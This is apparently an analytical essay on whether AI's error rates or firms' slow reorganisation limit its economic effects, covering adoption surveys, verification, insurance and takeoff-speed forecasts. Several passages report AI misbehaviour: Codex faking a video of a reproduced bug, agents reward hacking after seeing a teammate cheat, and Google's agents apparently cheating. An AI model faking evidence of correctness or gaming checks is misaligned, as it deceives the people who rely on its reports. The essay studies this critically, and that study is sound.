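| New firms and old ones | Gain about equally | New firms lead |
| Firms that redesigned their work | Do little better than others | Do much better |
| Experienced users | Lose part of their lead with each new model | Keep building on what they have learned |

#### Do better models bring a jump in use?

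Between November 2025 and April 2026, the longest task that a leading model completed half the time went from about five hours to more than seventeen. Over nearly the same months, the Census figure rose by three points at most. This is evidence against errors being the main obstacle to starting to use AI, but errors could still be the main obstacle to using it more, because a firm that went from one chatbot user to a hundred would have answered yes to the survey both times.

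Anthropic's data on tasks have less of this problem. The range of work people brought to Claude barely widened in the three months after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model. In February 2026, Anthropic found that almost all the work tasks had appeared in its earlier samples. The share of occupations in which people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks stayed at about 49%.

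If better models were leading more firms to use AI, use should tend to exceed firms' own forecasts, because firms know their plans but can't know how good next year's models will be. Even a specialist like Cotra underestimated them. TechInformed summarises a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared firms' forecasts with their actual use. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter over six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, a little over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and a little over 21% were. The latest share, about a quarter, does exceed the 22% or so that Bonney and colleagues reported firms expected by autumn 2026, which might be an early sign that better models are leading more firms to use AI.

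In 2025, 32% of respondents to McKinsey's survey expected AI to reduce their headcount within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction in 2026, according to *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. Either AI's errors or slow reorganisation would explain the shortfall.

Some firms can't adopt a better model quickly even if errors are holding them back. Pan and colleagues found teams that had fitted their instructions and tests so closely to one model that a newer one broke their agent. These teams kept the old model running alongside the new one. They faced a small version of the problem old factories had with electricity, which they had created by working around errors.

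The product around a model also affects how much people delegate to it. In a later edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) scored how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code, its tool for programmers, scored 0.26 points higher than chats that used the same class of model. A blog post typically took 13 rounds of discussion in chat and a single instruction in Claude Code. People who choose Claude Code are probably already more willing to delegate, but differences in error rates alone can't explain a gap within one class of model.

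#### Does quick-to-check work go first?

Firms seem to use generative AI mostly for work that people can easily check. In the Census survey, the most common uses were writing or editing (85% of the firms whose workers used it), searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%). Most people can quickly judge a paragraph of marketing copy, for example. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts adoption in the information sector, which includes software, at 39.7%, twice the national rate.

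Slow reorganisation would produce much the same pattern. A software company already keeps its work in files that a model can read, and it already reviews and tests what people produce. A warehouse has to change more to use AI, and a language model can do less of its work. Strategy and business development, where a bad decision may take years to show, was the second most common function for AI in the Census survey, at 45%. Firms are probably using AI there to write drafts and gather background, which again need little checking, but the survey does not record that.

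Call centres are the best-known case of AI replacing work that is quick to check. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts global call-centre headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount fell year on year in each of the last eight quarters, the first such declines in company data going back to 2009. The decline started in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while the others kept growing, so a general slump in hiring is an unlikely cause.

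The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still growing. In *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg), Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI is helping the industry grow. This growth is compatible with a wider decline in jobs if companies are moving the remaining ones from rich countries to cheaper ones. The Philippine total also covers much more than call centres.

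Call centres had few obstacles of either kind, so we can't tell from the fall in their headcount which kind matters more. Errors come to light quickly there, and the work was ready to hand over. A company that has outsourced its support line has already written down what the agents should say and how it will measure their performance, so it can give the same instructions to a machine. Yet change can be slow even there. Headcount has fallen by about 5% in nearly three years, although AI had made support workers 15% more productive in an experiment that began before ChatGPT.

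#### Do new firms lead?

If reorganisation is the main obstacle, a new firm should do better with AI than an older rival because it has no old routines to replace. Basso says that start-ups get the most from AI because large companies have to change their structure, which some of their managers have an interest in keeping. Yotzov and colleagues find that younger British firms are more likely to use AI. But the link weakens when they compare firms with similar size, productivity, pay and directors' age, and the firm's age is no longer a reliable predictor.

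That last adjustment may remove part of the effect the test is meant to measure. New firms tend to have young directors, who may be more willing to change routines, and that willingness could be one reason new firms are better at using AI. Larger firms also use AI more, which doesn't clearly support either explanation. They have more routines to change, but they can spread the cost of training and testing over more staff.

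People who work for themselves have the least to reorganise. In Anthropic's interviews, 47% of independent workers, such as entrepreneurs and people with side projects, described real economic gains from AI, compared with 14% of people employed by institutions. This is the strongest sign in these surveys that organisations limit the gains from AI. But freelancers keep the money from working faster and employees usually don't, so the two groups may differ more in what they earn from AI than in what they produce with it.

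Testing this requires comparing output per worker at firms founded since 2022 with output per worker at older firms doing the same work. Yotzov and colleagues note that their survey does not cover firms that have yet to open.

#### Do redesign and experience pay?

Consultants have the most direct evidence for redesign. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) finds that "high performers" rebuilt their workflows around AI, while others added AI to existing ones. *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* (Gordon, 2026), a Fortune commentary presenting the investor Ming Lu's views, gives the survey's figures. About 6% of organisations are high performers, meaning that AI adds more than 5% to their operating profit. They are three times as likely as others to have redesigned workflows from end to end, which 21% of all adopters have done.

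Those numbers imply that a little over half of the high performers redesigned their work. They also imply that about one in six of the firms that redesigned were high performers, compared with about one in thirty of those that did not. So redesign, which McKinsey recommends, goes with success, but most firms that did it still lack a large gain. Success may also lead to redesign, since a firm that has found a profitable use for AI has good reason to rebuild around it.

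Experience seems to help individual users a little. In February 2026, people who had joined Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude itself. The lead was 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and 4 when it also controlled for the model, country and purpose. Claude judged 67% of chats successful in the previous sample, so a 4-point lead would remove about one failure in eight. But early users may have been more skilled to begin with, and those who got poor results had mostly left by the time Anthropic counted.

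The fact that users get better at AI with experience doesn't necessarily mean that slow reorganisation, rather than errors, holds firms back, because part of what users learn is where the tool goes wrong. In Gans's model, this is the main thing experience teaches them. The release of a new AI model would help tell the two kinds of learning apart, because knowledge of the old model's weak spots would go out of date while better routines would still be useful. Anthropic's comparison covers a single week, so it can't show whether experienced users' lead shrinks after each release.

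An experiment could settle much of this. A company could randomly assign its teams to get a better model, help redesigning their work, both, or neither. If the better model alone brought most of the gain, errors would be the main obstacle at that company. METR's November pilot used random assignment to compare two models, but everyone did the same task and no work was redesigned. Nobody appears to have published the full experiment for ordinary office work.

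## Will the errors be fixed in the models, or must firms build checks around them?

If newer models fix the errors, unreliability may delay AI's economic impact for much less time than old buildings delayed electricity's. If every firm, profession and court instead has to build its own way of catching AI's mistakes, errors would slow AI much as old buildings slowed electricity. Some people also expect AI to do the reorganising that firms would otherwise have to do themselves, in which case little of the comparison with electricity would apply.

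### Why a better model may not end the checking

Frey argues that firms need checks because AI differs from earlier computing. Spreadsheets, email and the web made it faster to calculate and to find things, but a report found online was the same report that sat on the library shelf. AI writes the report itself, and can make mistakes that look right. Whoever checks it needs the knowledge that the AI was supposed to replace, and sometimes has to work through the whole argument again. Frey adds that mistakes do more harm as AI moves from writing to acting, because an agent can move money or delete a database before anyone has looked.

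People check AI's work partly because it may be wrong, and by the delegation rule this reason weakens as errors become rarer. But they also check because somebody has to answer for the result. The Texas judge makes lawyers certify their AI-drafted language, and until that rule changes, they have to do the same checking whether the model invents one citation in ten or one in ten thousand.

Frey's own example suggests that software could take over some of this work. Sullivan & Cromwell cited cases that did not exist, and a program can check in seconds whether a case exists. A legal software company could add that lookup to its product for every law firm at once. But if a brief cites 40 cases, and a lawyer needs one minute to confirm that each exists and ten minutes to decide whether it supports the argument, the lookup saves only 40 of the 440 minutes. The most embarrassing errors could disappear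 soon, but most of the checking time would remain until lawyers also trusted a model's reading of a case.

### Slow change whatever the error rate

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI would change the economy slowly even if the models improved very fast. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, "normal" means comparable to electricity or the internet, which they regard as transformative. They distinguish four stages: inventing new methods, building products, deciding to use them, and the wider changes in organisations, laws and habits that follow. Each stage has its own speed limits, and they expect the whole process to take decades.

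In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan lists the gap between capability and reliability as a limit on building products, and organisational change and law as limits on a later stage. On this view, fixing the errors would remove the first source of delay but not the second.

Their best evidence that errors need local checks comes from hospitals. Epic, a medical records software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In old records that input revealed the diagnosis, but on a ward it was available only after a doctor had spotted the illness. A hospital that relied on Epic's accuracy figure would have been badly misled, and testing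 the tool on its own patients would have shown the problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why developers can't simply fix such errors from a distance. The program AlphaZero could learn chess in hours by playing against itself because losing a game does no harm. Driverless cars took more than two decades because developers had to make each round of learning on real roads safe before expanding the next. Much of what a company knows is unwritten, and privacy rules limit what it can share with an AI developer. The learning may therefore have to happen separately in each industry, and sometimes in each company.

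Narayanan and Kapoor's critics mostly attack a different part of the argument. The 2026 essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that electricity is the wrong comparison for something that imitates thought, and that the slowness of institutions is evidence about institutions, not about the technology. But it grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong that the job market will still be recognisable in 2035. That leaves their forecast of slow economic effects largely intact, and the dispute is about how large the change will eventually be.

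theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, goes more directly at the forecast. The blogger has yet to hear a reason why AI can't do any particular thing a person does, including managing other AIs. If a model lacks a skill, a developer can pay people to let it record them at work and then train on the recordings. By this argument, checking is one more task for AI to learn.

A model trained on recordings would probably learn what a good accountant does. It would learn less about whether the accounts were right, which may not become clear for years, if ever. Even a model that had learned to check perfectly would face the obstacles listed in *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, including court cases, legal compliance and old computer systems. The essay accuses people who expect rapid automation of dismissing these obstacles with vague remarks about competitive pressure.

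Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, describe knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". People decide what to build, somebody builds it, and people test the result and take responsibility for it. AI has greatly compressed the middle layer. They cite Demirer and colleagues' finding of a gap between code written and software released. They expect the outer layers to remain hard to automate even as models improve.

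But much of the last layer is testing, and people test code partly because it is unreliable. If errors became rarer, that layer should shrink too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that society can choose to keep people accountable, through norms, law and policy, even if the technical obstacles disappear. Their forecast is therefore partly a recommendation, and it could prove wrong if firms chose not to keep people accountable, whereas falling error rates alone would not refute it.

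Some firms seem to be relying less on human checks. The company that He and colleagues studied let more code through without human review as AI review spread. Narayanan and Kapoor regard well-known disasters with unsupervised agents as rare exceptions, but they say nobody has good data on how often people use AI for high-stakes work with little supervision.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept the argument of their original essay but marked its limits more clearly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that they would be more likely to be wrong if AI began to improve itself. Narayanan made a similar exception in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still held, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, that the speed of human and organisational change would limit AI's effects more than progress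 in capabilities would.

### Checks that loosen with experience

Frey writes as if someone will have to verify AI's output more or less permanently, but a pilot scheme in Utah reduces human checks in stages. According to Becker's Hospital Review (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026), AI from the company Nolla Health can now issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions retrospectively until the 500th, and then checks a sample each week.

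If the first 100 prescriptions contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 3%, and if the first 500 contain none, it is probably below about 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne cream, where a mistake usually causes a rash, but not nearly good enough for chemotherapy.

The time such a scheme takes depends on how often the decision comes up. A service that writes 100 prescriptions a week reaches 500 in five weeks, while a law firm that files 25 emergency motions a year would need twenty years to reach the same number. Firms can move to lighter checks quickly when decisions are frequent and similar, but may never be able to when they are rare.

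Rapid progress in models can even make it harder for a firm to establish how reliable they are, because a new version makes the old record out of date. A firm that sees ten cases a week needs nearly a year to collect 500, and the developer may have replaced the model two or three times by then. The firm then has to stay with the old model, trust the new one on less evidence, or start collecting again. Developers could help by showing that a new version does at least as well as the old one on the firm's past cases, provided the firm kept good records of them.

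Insurance is another institution Frey wants, and it helped make early electrical wiring safer. Insurers have begun to cover AI's mistakes. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that insurers at Lloyd's of London were covering losses from faulty AI tools through a start-up called Armilla. A policy could pay out if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with audits and a certification standard for AI agents, AIUC-1.

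By contrast, the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from policies, the Financial Times reported in November 2025. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the paper that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not thousands of losses at once from one AI provider's mistake.

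Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000 to an AI error. If the errors are unrelated, about 100 firms make a claim in a typical year, costing the insurer around $10 million. If all the firms use one model and a single flaw affects them all, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year out of a hundred. The average cost is the same, but a small insurer could not survive the bad year. Early electric mills were easier to insure because factory fires were mostly separate events.

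### A worker who fits into the office as it is

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument that models will become reliable and also do the reorganising that firms would otherwise have to do themselves. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted something like a "drop-in remote worker" by about the end of 2027. This AI agent would join a company like a new employee, learn its ways, use the same software as its colleagues and work on a project alone for weeks until it was finished.

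If he is right, the electricity comparison fails on its most important point. Unlike a motor, a drop-in worker would adapt to the existing workplace and could then help to redesign it. Aschenbrenner also thought that fitting earlier, weaker models into companies would take a lot of tedious work, possibly so much that drop-in workers would arrive first. Many firms would then skip the weaker models, and the economic gains would come fairly suddenly.

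Two and a half years later, the part of Aschenbrenner's prediction about capability looks right so far, at least for software. The part about employees looks weaker, since Hong and Naam both found that leading models fall well short on organisations' own work. The forecast period has another year left.

AI also has the advantage of reaching users over existing networks. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deployment is not the same as diffusion, which depends on how much people use a new capability and for what. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day.

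However, the end of that story supports the other side. With GPT-5, OpenAI added a switch that chose the right kind of model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. A year of waiting for users to change their habits had not achieved this. But the switch worked because users didn't have to do anything differently. A firm that wants an agent to approve payments has to give it access to accounts, set limits and decide who answers for mistakes, and no automatic switch can do that. OpenAI also sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help fit its models into their work, which suggests that the models can't yet do this themselves.

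Much of this fitting is programming, though, which AI does well. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code. If agents can also write the software that connects a model to a company's old systems, and the tests for it, work that used to take a consultancy months could take days.

In May 2026, Google made one of the most ambitious claims of this kind, saying that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan, with Stephan Rabanser and two other colleagues, pointed out that the prompt had grown to many thousands of lines. Google had not checked whether the agents copied existing code, and it released neither the code nor the logs. After the agents appeared to cheat in an earlier run, Google's team added measures that included an agent to detect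 cheating. The critics still counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can make progress for very long periods without getting stuck.

Agents can also fake the evidence that their work is correct. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes asking OpenAI's Codex to reproduce a software bug. It produced a convincing video of the feature working before a change to the code and failing after it. A less experienced person might have accepted the video, but Luu felt that something was off, tried the feature by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to stage the failure. He still found the tool so useful that he began using agents more and more heavily.

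A test can mislead even if the agent is trying to do the job properly. Suppose an agent connects a company's payment system to a supplier's price list and wrongly assumes that the prices include tax. It writes code on that assumption, then writes a test based on the same assumption, so the test passes even though every invoice is wrong. Someone who had written the test from the contract, without seeing the code, would probably have caught the mistake.

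Evidence from open-source developers suggests that supervision still matters. In SWE-chat, a record of developers' sessions with coding agents cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, only 44% of the agents' code survived into the changes that developers saved. Changes made with almost no human review introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of changes written by humans. The developers chose to share their sessions, so they may not be typical, and people who skip review may also be less careful in other ways.

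### Can AI check AI?

If a second AI can catch the first one's mistakes, the verification tax may consist mostly of computing costs, with few people needed to do the checking. Catalini and colleagues doubt that it can, because the two may share blind spots.

Suppose an AI does 10,000 tasks and gets 1,000 wrong. Each AI checker misses one in five of the errors it can recognise, independently of the other checkers. In the last column of the table, no checker can recognise 200 of the 1,000 errors, because they come from a misunderstanding that all the models share, perhaps because they learned from the same misleading texts.

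| AI checkers | Errors left if none are shared | Errors left if one in five is shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One | 200 | 360 |
| Two | 40 | 232 |
| Three | 8 | 206 |

If errors are unrelated, three checkers raise accuracy from 90% to 99.92%. If some errors are shared, the second checker still helps, but the third barely does, and adding more can't bring the total below 200 errors. Reaching 99.9% accuracy would require that no more than one in a hundred of the original errors be shared.

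A firm could easily underestimate how many errors get past two checkers. If it tested only one checker from the last column, it would find that it misses 36% of errors. If it then assumed that a second would miss 36% of the errors the first one missed, it would expect about 130 to get past both, but the real figure is 232. To measure the overlap, the firm has to run both checkers on tasks whose answers it already knows and count how often they miss the same error.

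More checkers also raise more false alarms. If each of three checkers wrongly rejects 5% of correct work, about 1,280 of the 9,000 correct results will get at least one rejection. A person or another AI then has to sort these from the real errors.

Models seem to share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. So as models improve, they make fewer errors, but those that remain may be harder for another model to catch. Errors on test questions are only a rough guide to how well one model can check another's finished work, though, because spotting a mistake is often easier than avoiding it.

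Agents that start out different may also become more alike as they work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, found that 94% of agents that rarely cheated alone cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A checker that sees its colleagues' conversation may therefore be worse than one that sees only the finished work. Firms have long had an equivalent rule for people, and usually don't let auditors join the teams whose accounts they audit.

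The most useful check is fully independent of the model. For example, the program Lean accepts or rejects a proof by fixed rules, and a bank's record shows whether a payment arrived. The firm would discover the tax mistake above when the supplier first sent a reminder for the unpaid part of a bill, or sooner if a program compared each total with the contract.

Who has to build such checks depends on where the facts are. Court decisions are mostly public, so one company can build a citation lookup and sell it to every law firm as quickly as a developer can release a new model. The terms a company has agreed with its suppliers are kept inside the company, some in old systems and some only in an employee's memory. To check against those, the company has to arrange access and permissions and tidy its records itself, even if an agent writes all the code.

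## What do errors and slow adoption imply for takeoff speed?

AI could improve quickly and still change the economy slowly if each company has to build its own checks and reorganise around them. Researchers disagree about whether to call that a fast takeoff, because some measure takeoff by economic output and others by what AI can do.

### Output or automation

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. AI Impacts, a research group, lists this definition beside older ones from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who classified takeoffs by how long they last. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would require growth of about 19% a year for four years, compared with about 3% a year now.

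Suppose AI can do everything people do, so that total output is what people produce plus what AI produces. If AI's output triples every year, it grows from about 1% of people's output to 100% in four years, which roughly doubles the economy. The economy then doubles again in the next year, so this takeoff only just counts as slow. If AI's output grew tenfold a year instead, it could go from 12.5% of people's output to 125% in a single year, and the economy would double with almost no warning.

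The tripling case would also feel sudden. After three of the four years, AI would have added only a third to output, and the other two thirds would come in the last year. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, similarly argues that steady technical progress could stay nearly invisible in GDP until late. In what is evidently his own reply, Christiano raised his odds of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%. He also thought takeoff might be slow because AI that can only do short tasks still needs people for the long ones, and he saw perhaps a 30% chance that this alone would make takeoff clearly slow.

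Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, forecasts what AI could do rather than what people will use it for. He gave even odds that AI would take less than three years to go from being able to readily do 20% of the world's cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of it, assuming it gets there by 2100. When he counted only AI research, the chance of going from 20% to all of it within three years fell to about 30%.

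Davidson expected the economic effects to take longer. He thought that if AI remains under human control, it would take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%. New technologies usually spread slowly, workers and organisations resist their own replacement, and people would be cautious about handing over important decisions. Such a takeoff would be fast by his measure of capability, but GDP might not double in any single year.

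### Why growth may speed up only gradually

Some people in the AI industry expect the economy to grow far faster than it has in the past. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says AI could push economic growth to 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that annual growth could reach 30% or more in the coming decade, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s.

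The argument that AI could push growth above 10% has a basis in ordinary growth theory. Extra machines normally bring smaller and smaller gains because there are only so many people to work with them. If AI replaces the people, a new data centre adds workers as well as machines, and the extra output can pay for more data centres. Nothing in the theory then keeps growth below 10%.

Takeoff speed depends on how quickly AI can take over tasks. The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a rough estimate in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025). He assumes that the share of tasks that take a person longer than a given time halves whenever that time doubles. Each doubling of AI's time horizon then halves the share of tasks it can't do. If horizons double every six months, AI goes from handling half of an industry's tasks to handling 97% in two years. Requiring higher reliability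 would delay this rise more than it would slow it, since horizons at 80% success have grown about as fast as those at 50%. But Barak's estimate leaves out adoption, and he notes that past automation was slow and steady, covering at most a few per cent of tasks a year.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept the theory but doubt that its conditions will hold in practice. They expect AI's capabilities to keep exploding, but they consider economic growth of 10% or more a year "extremely unlikely" in the next 10–15 years and 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline. They suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of only 4.7% a year, whereas growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30.

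| Growth a year | Time for the economy to double | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | Recent American trend |
| 4–5% | 14–18 years | Moll and Imas's baseline |
| 10–15% | 5–7 years | Amodei |
| 19% | 4 years | Christiano's slow takeoff |
| 30% | Under 3 years | Aschenbrenner |
| 100% | 1 year | Christiano's fast takeoff, and Moll and Imas's reading of Douglas |

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five things. Automation must spread quickly across the whole economy. People must keep spending heavily on what machines make, rather than shifting their money to goods and services that still need human workers or scarce materials. There must be buyers for the output and firms willing to invest in producing it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain. AI must also speed up technological progress by automating research. Moll and Imas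 don't list errors, but errors directly affect how quickly automation spreads. The two economists have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033, which is a safer claim than their main one, about 10% growth.

Jones and Tonetti find that most past growth depended on machines taking over new tasks, which is a historical reason to focus on how quickly automation spreads. They estimate that machine productivity has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than human productivity, so errors or old routines that keep tasks in human hands could hold back growth.

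Daron Acemoglu, one of the most cautious forecasters, expects AI to barely change national productivity, partly because success at many tasks is hard to check. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* explains that, in his view, AI quickly learns tasks with clear measures of success but can only imitate average human performance on the rest, such as diagnosing a cough or choosing whom to hire. He expects workers to move from the easy tasks to the hard ones, where AI helps little.

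Anthropic's economic scenarios depend heavily on how much AI is used. The table compares the three inputs to Korinek and colleagues' model, starting from its mid-2026 figures. The share of work done with AI is the product of the first two rows.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Cases in which people use it | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
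| Work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain per use | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but people used it in only 20% of cases, the direct gain in total factor productivity would shrink by about two thirds. Korinek and colleagues cite David's work on the dynamo as one reason for assuming use will lag.

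Only the extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth, at 15% a year in 2030. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, this scenario would probably require self-improving AI and rapid adoption. Even at 15% a year, the economy wouldn't double in four years, so the scenario falls short of Christiano's slow takeoff, at least by 2030. Nearly all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so we can't tell from today's statistics which one the economy is following.

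### How a reliability threshold could make the change sudden

The programmer Andre Infante argues in *When Will AI Transform the Economy?* that AI's usefulness may rise slowly for years and then very fast, whereas the gradual forecasts assume it rises smoothly. In his example, a firm that translates books pays a translator $18,000 for 300 hours of work on a 5,000-sentence book. Reviewing a machine's translation takes 100 hours and costs $6,000, plus the cost of redoing the wrong sentences. Each wrong sentence that reaches print costs the firm $50 in future business.

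If the machine gets 90% of sentences right and redoing a sentence costs as much as translating it, a reviewed translation costs about $7,800. Publishing without review would cost $25,000 in lost business. At about 97.4% accuracy, the two methods cost the same, roughly $6,500. Above that accuracy, the firm no longer needs translators, and their work on a book falls from about 108 hours to none.

The firm's costs don't jump when it switches, however. Each percentage point of accuracy saves $180 a book before the switch and $2,500 after it. Similarly, the blind users in Gans's model only break even at the reliability where they adopt a tool. A tool with twice that reliability is worth half as much to them as an error-free one.

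A threshold can therefore cause a sudden drop in employment without an equally sudden gain for the firm. Official statistics might still show a jump in productivity, because they count the translators' hours but not the reputation lost through printed errors. If accuracy improves quickly, the true gains also come fast. If errors fell tenfold a year from 10%, the translation firm would stop reviewing after about seven months, and its cost per book would drop from $7,800 to $250 in two years.

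In RAND's simulations for 2025–2045, economies that embrace autonomous agents grow 3.8 percentage points a year faster than those that limit AI to being a tool. RAND assumes that people solve the safety problems, so the estimate shows the potential gain from shifting to autonomous agents but not when any economy will make that shift.

Davidson adds a reason why slow reorganisation could make the change more abrupt. Automating a fifth of a job is awkward because someone has to separate that fifth from the rest, and firms usually take decades to restructure work this way. If AI goes from partly to fully capable in a few years, many firms won't have finished restructuring for the partial version. They might get little from AI until it can do the whole job, much as Aschenbrenner predicted for his drop-in remote worker.

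### A worked example with errors and reorganisation

How fast AI takes over work depends a lot on whether every task needs the same reliability. Suppose AI now fails 10% of the time at every task, and its error rate falls tenfold each year. If the success rates that tasks need are spread evenly from 90% to 99.999%, counting each extra nine as an equal step, a quarter of the work becomes ready for AI each year and adoption takes four years. If every task needs a 99.9% success rate, AI takes over no work for two years and then takes over all of it at once.

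Now suppose each firm also has to rebuild its operations, starting when AI first becomes reliable enough for its work. Rebuilding takes one to six years, with firms spread evenly across that range.

| Years from now | AI's error rate | Needs vary, no rebuilding | All need 99.9%, no rebuilding | Needs vary, with rebuilding | All need 99.9%, with rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
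| 2 | 0.1% | 50% | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 75% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.001% | 100% | 100% | 23% | 20% |
| 5 | Lower still | 100% | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| 6 | Lower still | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 7 | Lower still | 100% | 100% | 78% | 80% |
| 8 | Lower still | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

Rebuilding turns the sudden jump into a climb of about five years. It also makes the two cases, which look completely different without it, nearly identical from the fourth year on. An economist who saw only the national adoption figures could not tell whether AI had crossed one threshold or many.

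Firms that expected the improvement could start rebuilding early. If they all began now, a fifth would be ready when AI reached 99.9% in the second year, and the last would finish in the sixth year instead of the eighth. But starting early can be a bad investment. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) starts from a comparison much like the delegation rule, and adds that when a firm has to pay up front to fit AI into its work, the later savings must also cover that cost.

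Suppose rebuilding costs a firm $200,000, and the firm wants its money back within three years. AI that needs checking would save $40,000 a year, or $120,000 over three years, so the firm waits. AI that needs no checking would save $90,000 a year, or $270,000 over three years, so the firm goes ahead. In this case, unreliability delays the start of rebuilding, so the wait for reliable AI adds to the time that rebuilding takes.

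Errors also seem to be falling more slowly than in the example. METR's curves for software tasks imply that the error rate on a task of fixed length falls tenfold about every 18 months. On other work, errors seem to be falling even more slowly. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged whether a manager would accept an AI's answer without edits. The answers covered more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task taken from real occupations. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

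Mertens and colleagues estimate that at that pace failure rates halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years, so a tenfold fall takes seven to nine years. Raising the success rate from 90% to 99.999% would then take about three decades, compared with about six years at METR's pace for software. Errors would delay this kind of work far longer than the rebuilding in the example would. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88–97% by 2030, and at those rates many jobs could use AI only if its work were checked.

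Mertens and colleagues' results also show why a fast-growing time horizon is a poor guide to how fast errors are falling. Success rates were only about seven percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long, so a small improvement in accuracy lets a model match its old success rate on much longer tasks. Horizons therefore doubled every 2.7 months, while failure rates took more than two years to halve. They conclude that AI is improving across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in particular kinds of work.

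This is the best available evidence against a sudden takeoff outside software, but it has limits. Workers don't always agree about what a manager would accept, so even a perfect model might not score 100%. The data also end in 2025, before the models that brought the largest recent gains in software. And steady improvement in accuracy doesn't rule out sudden adoption, as the translation firm shows.

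### Does AI research escape the delay?

AI companies may have the least reason to delay adopting AI. Computers can test much of their work, and they often build the AI they use, so they know its weaknesses and can change it when it fails. They also have few old routines to replace, and regulation is less of an obstacle in a laboratory than in a hospital. For reasons like these, Davidson expected AI's effect on AI research to follow its capabilities fairly closely. Aschenbrenner argues in *From GPT-4 to AGI* that automating this research would create "intense feedback loops", in which better AI builds better AI.

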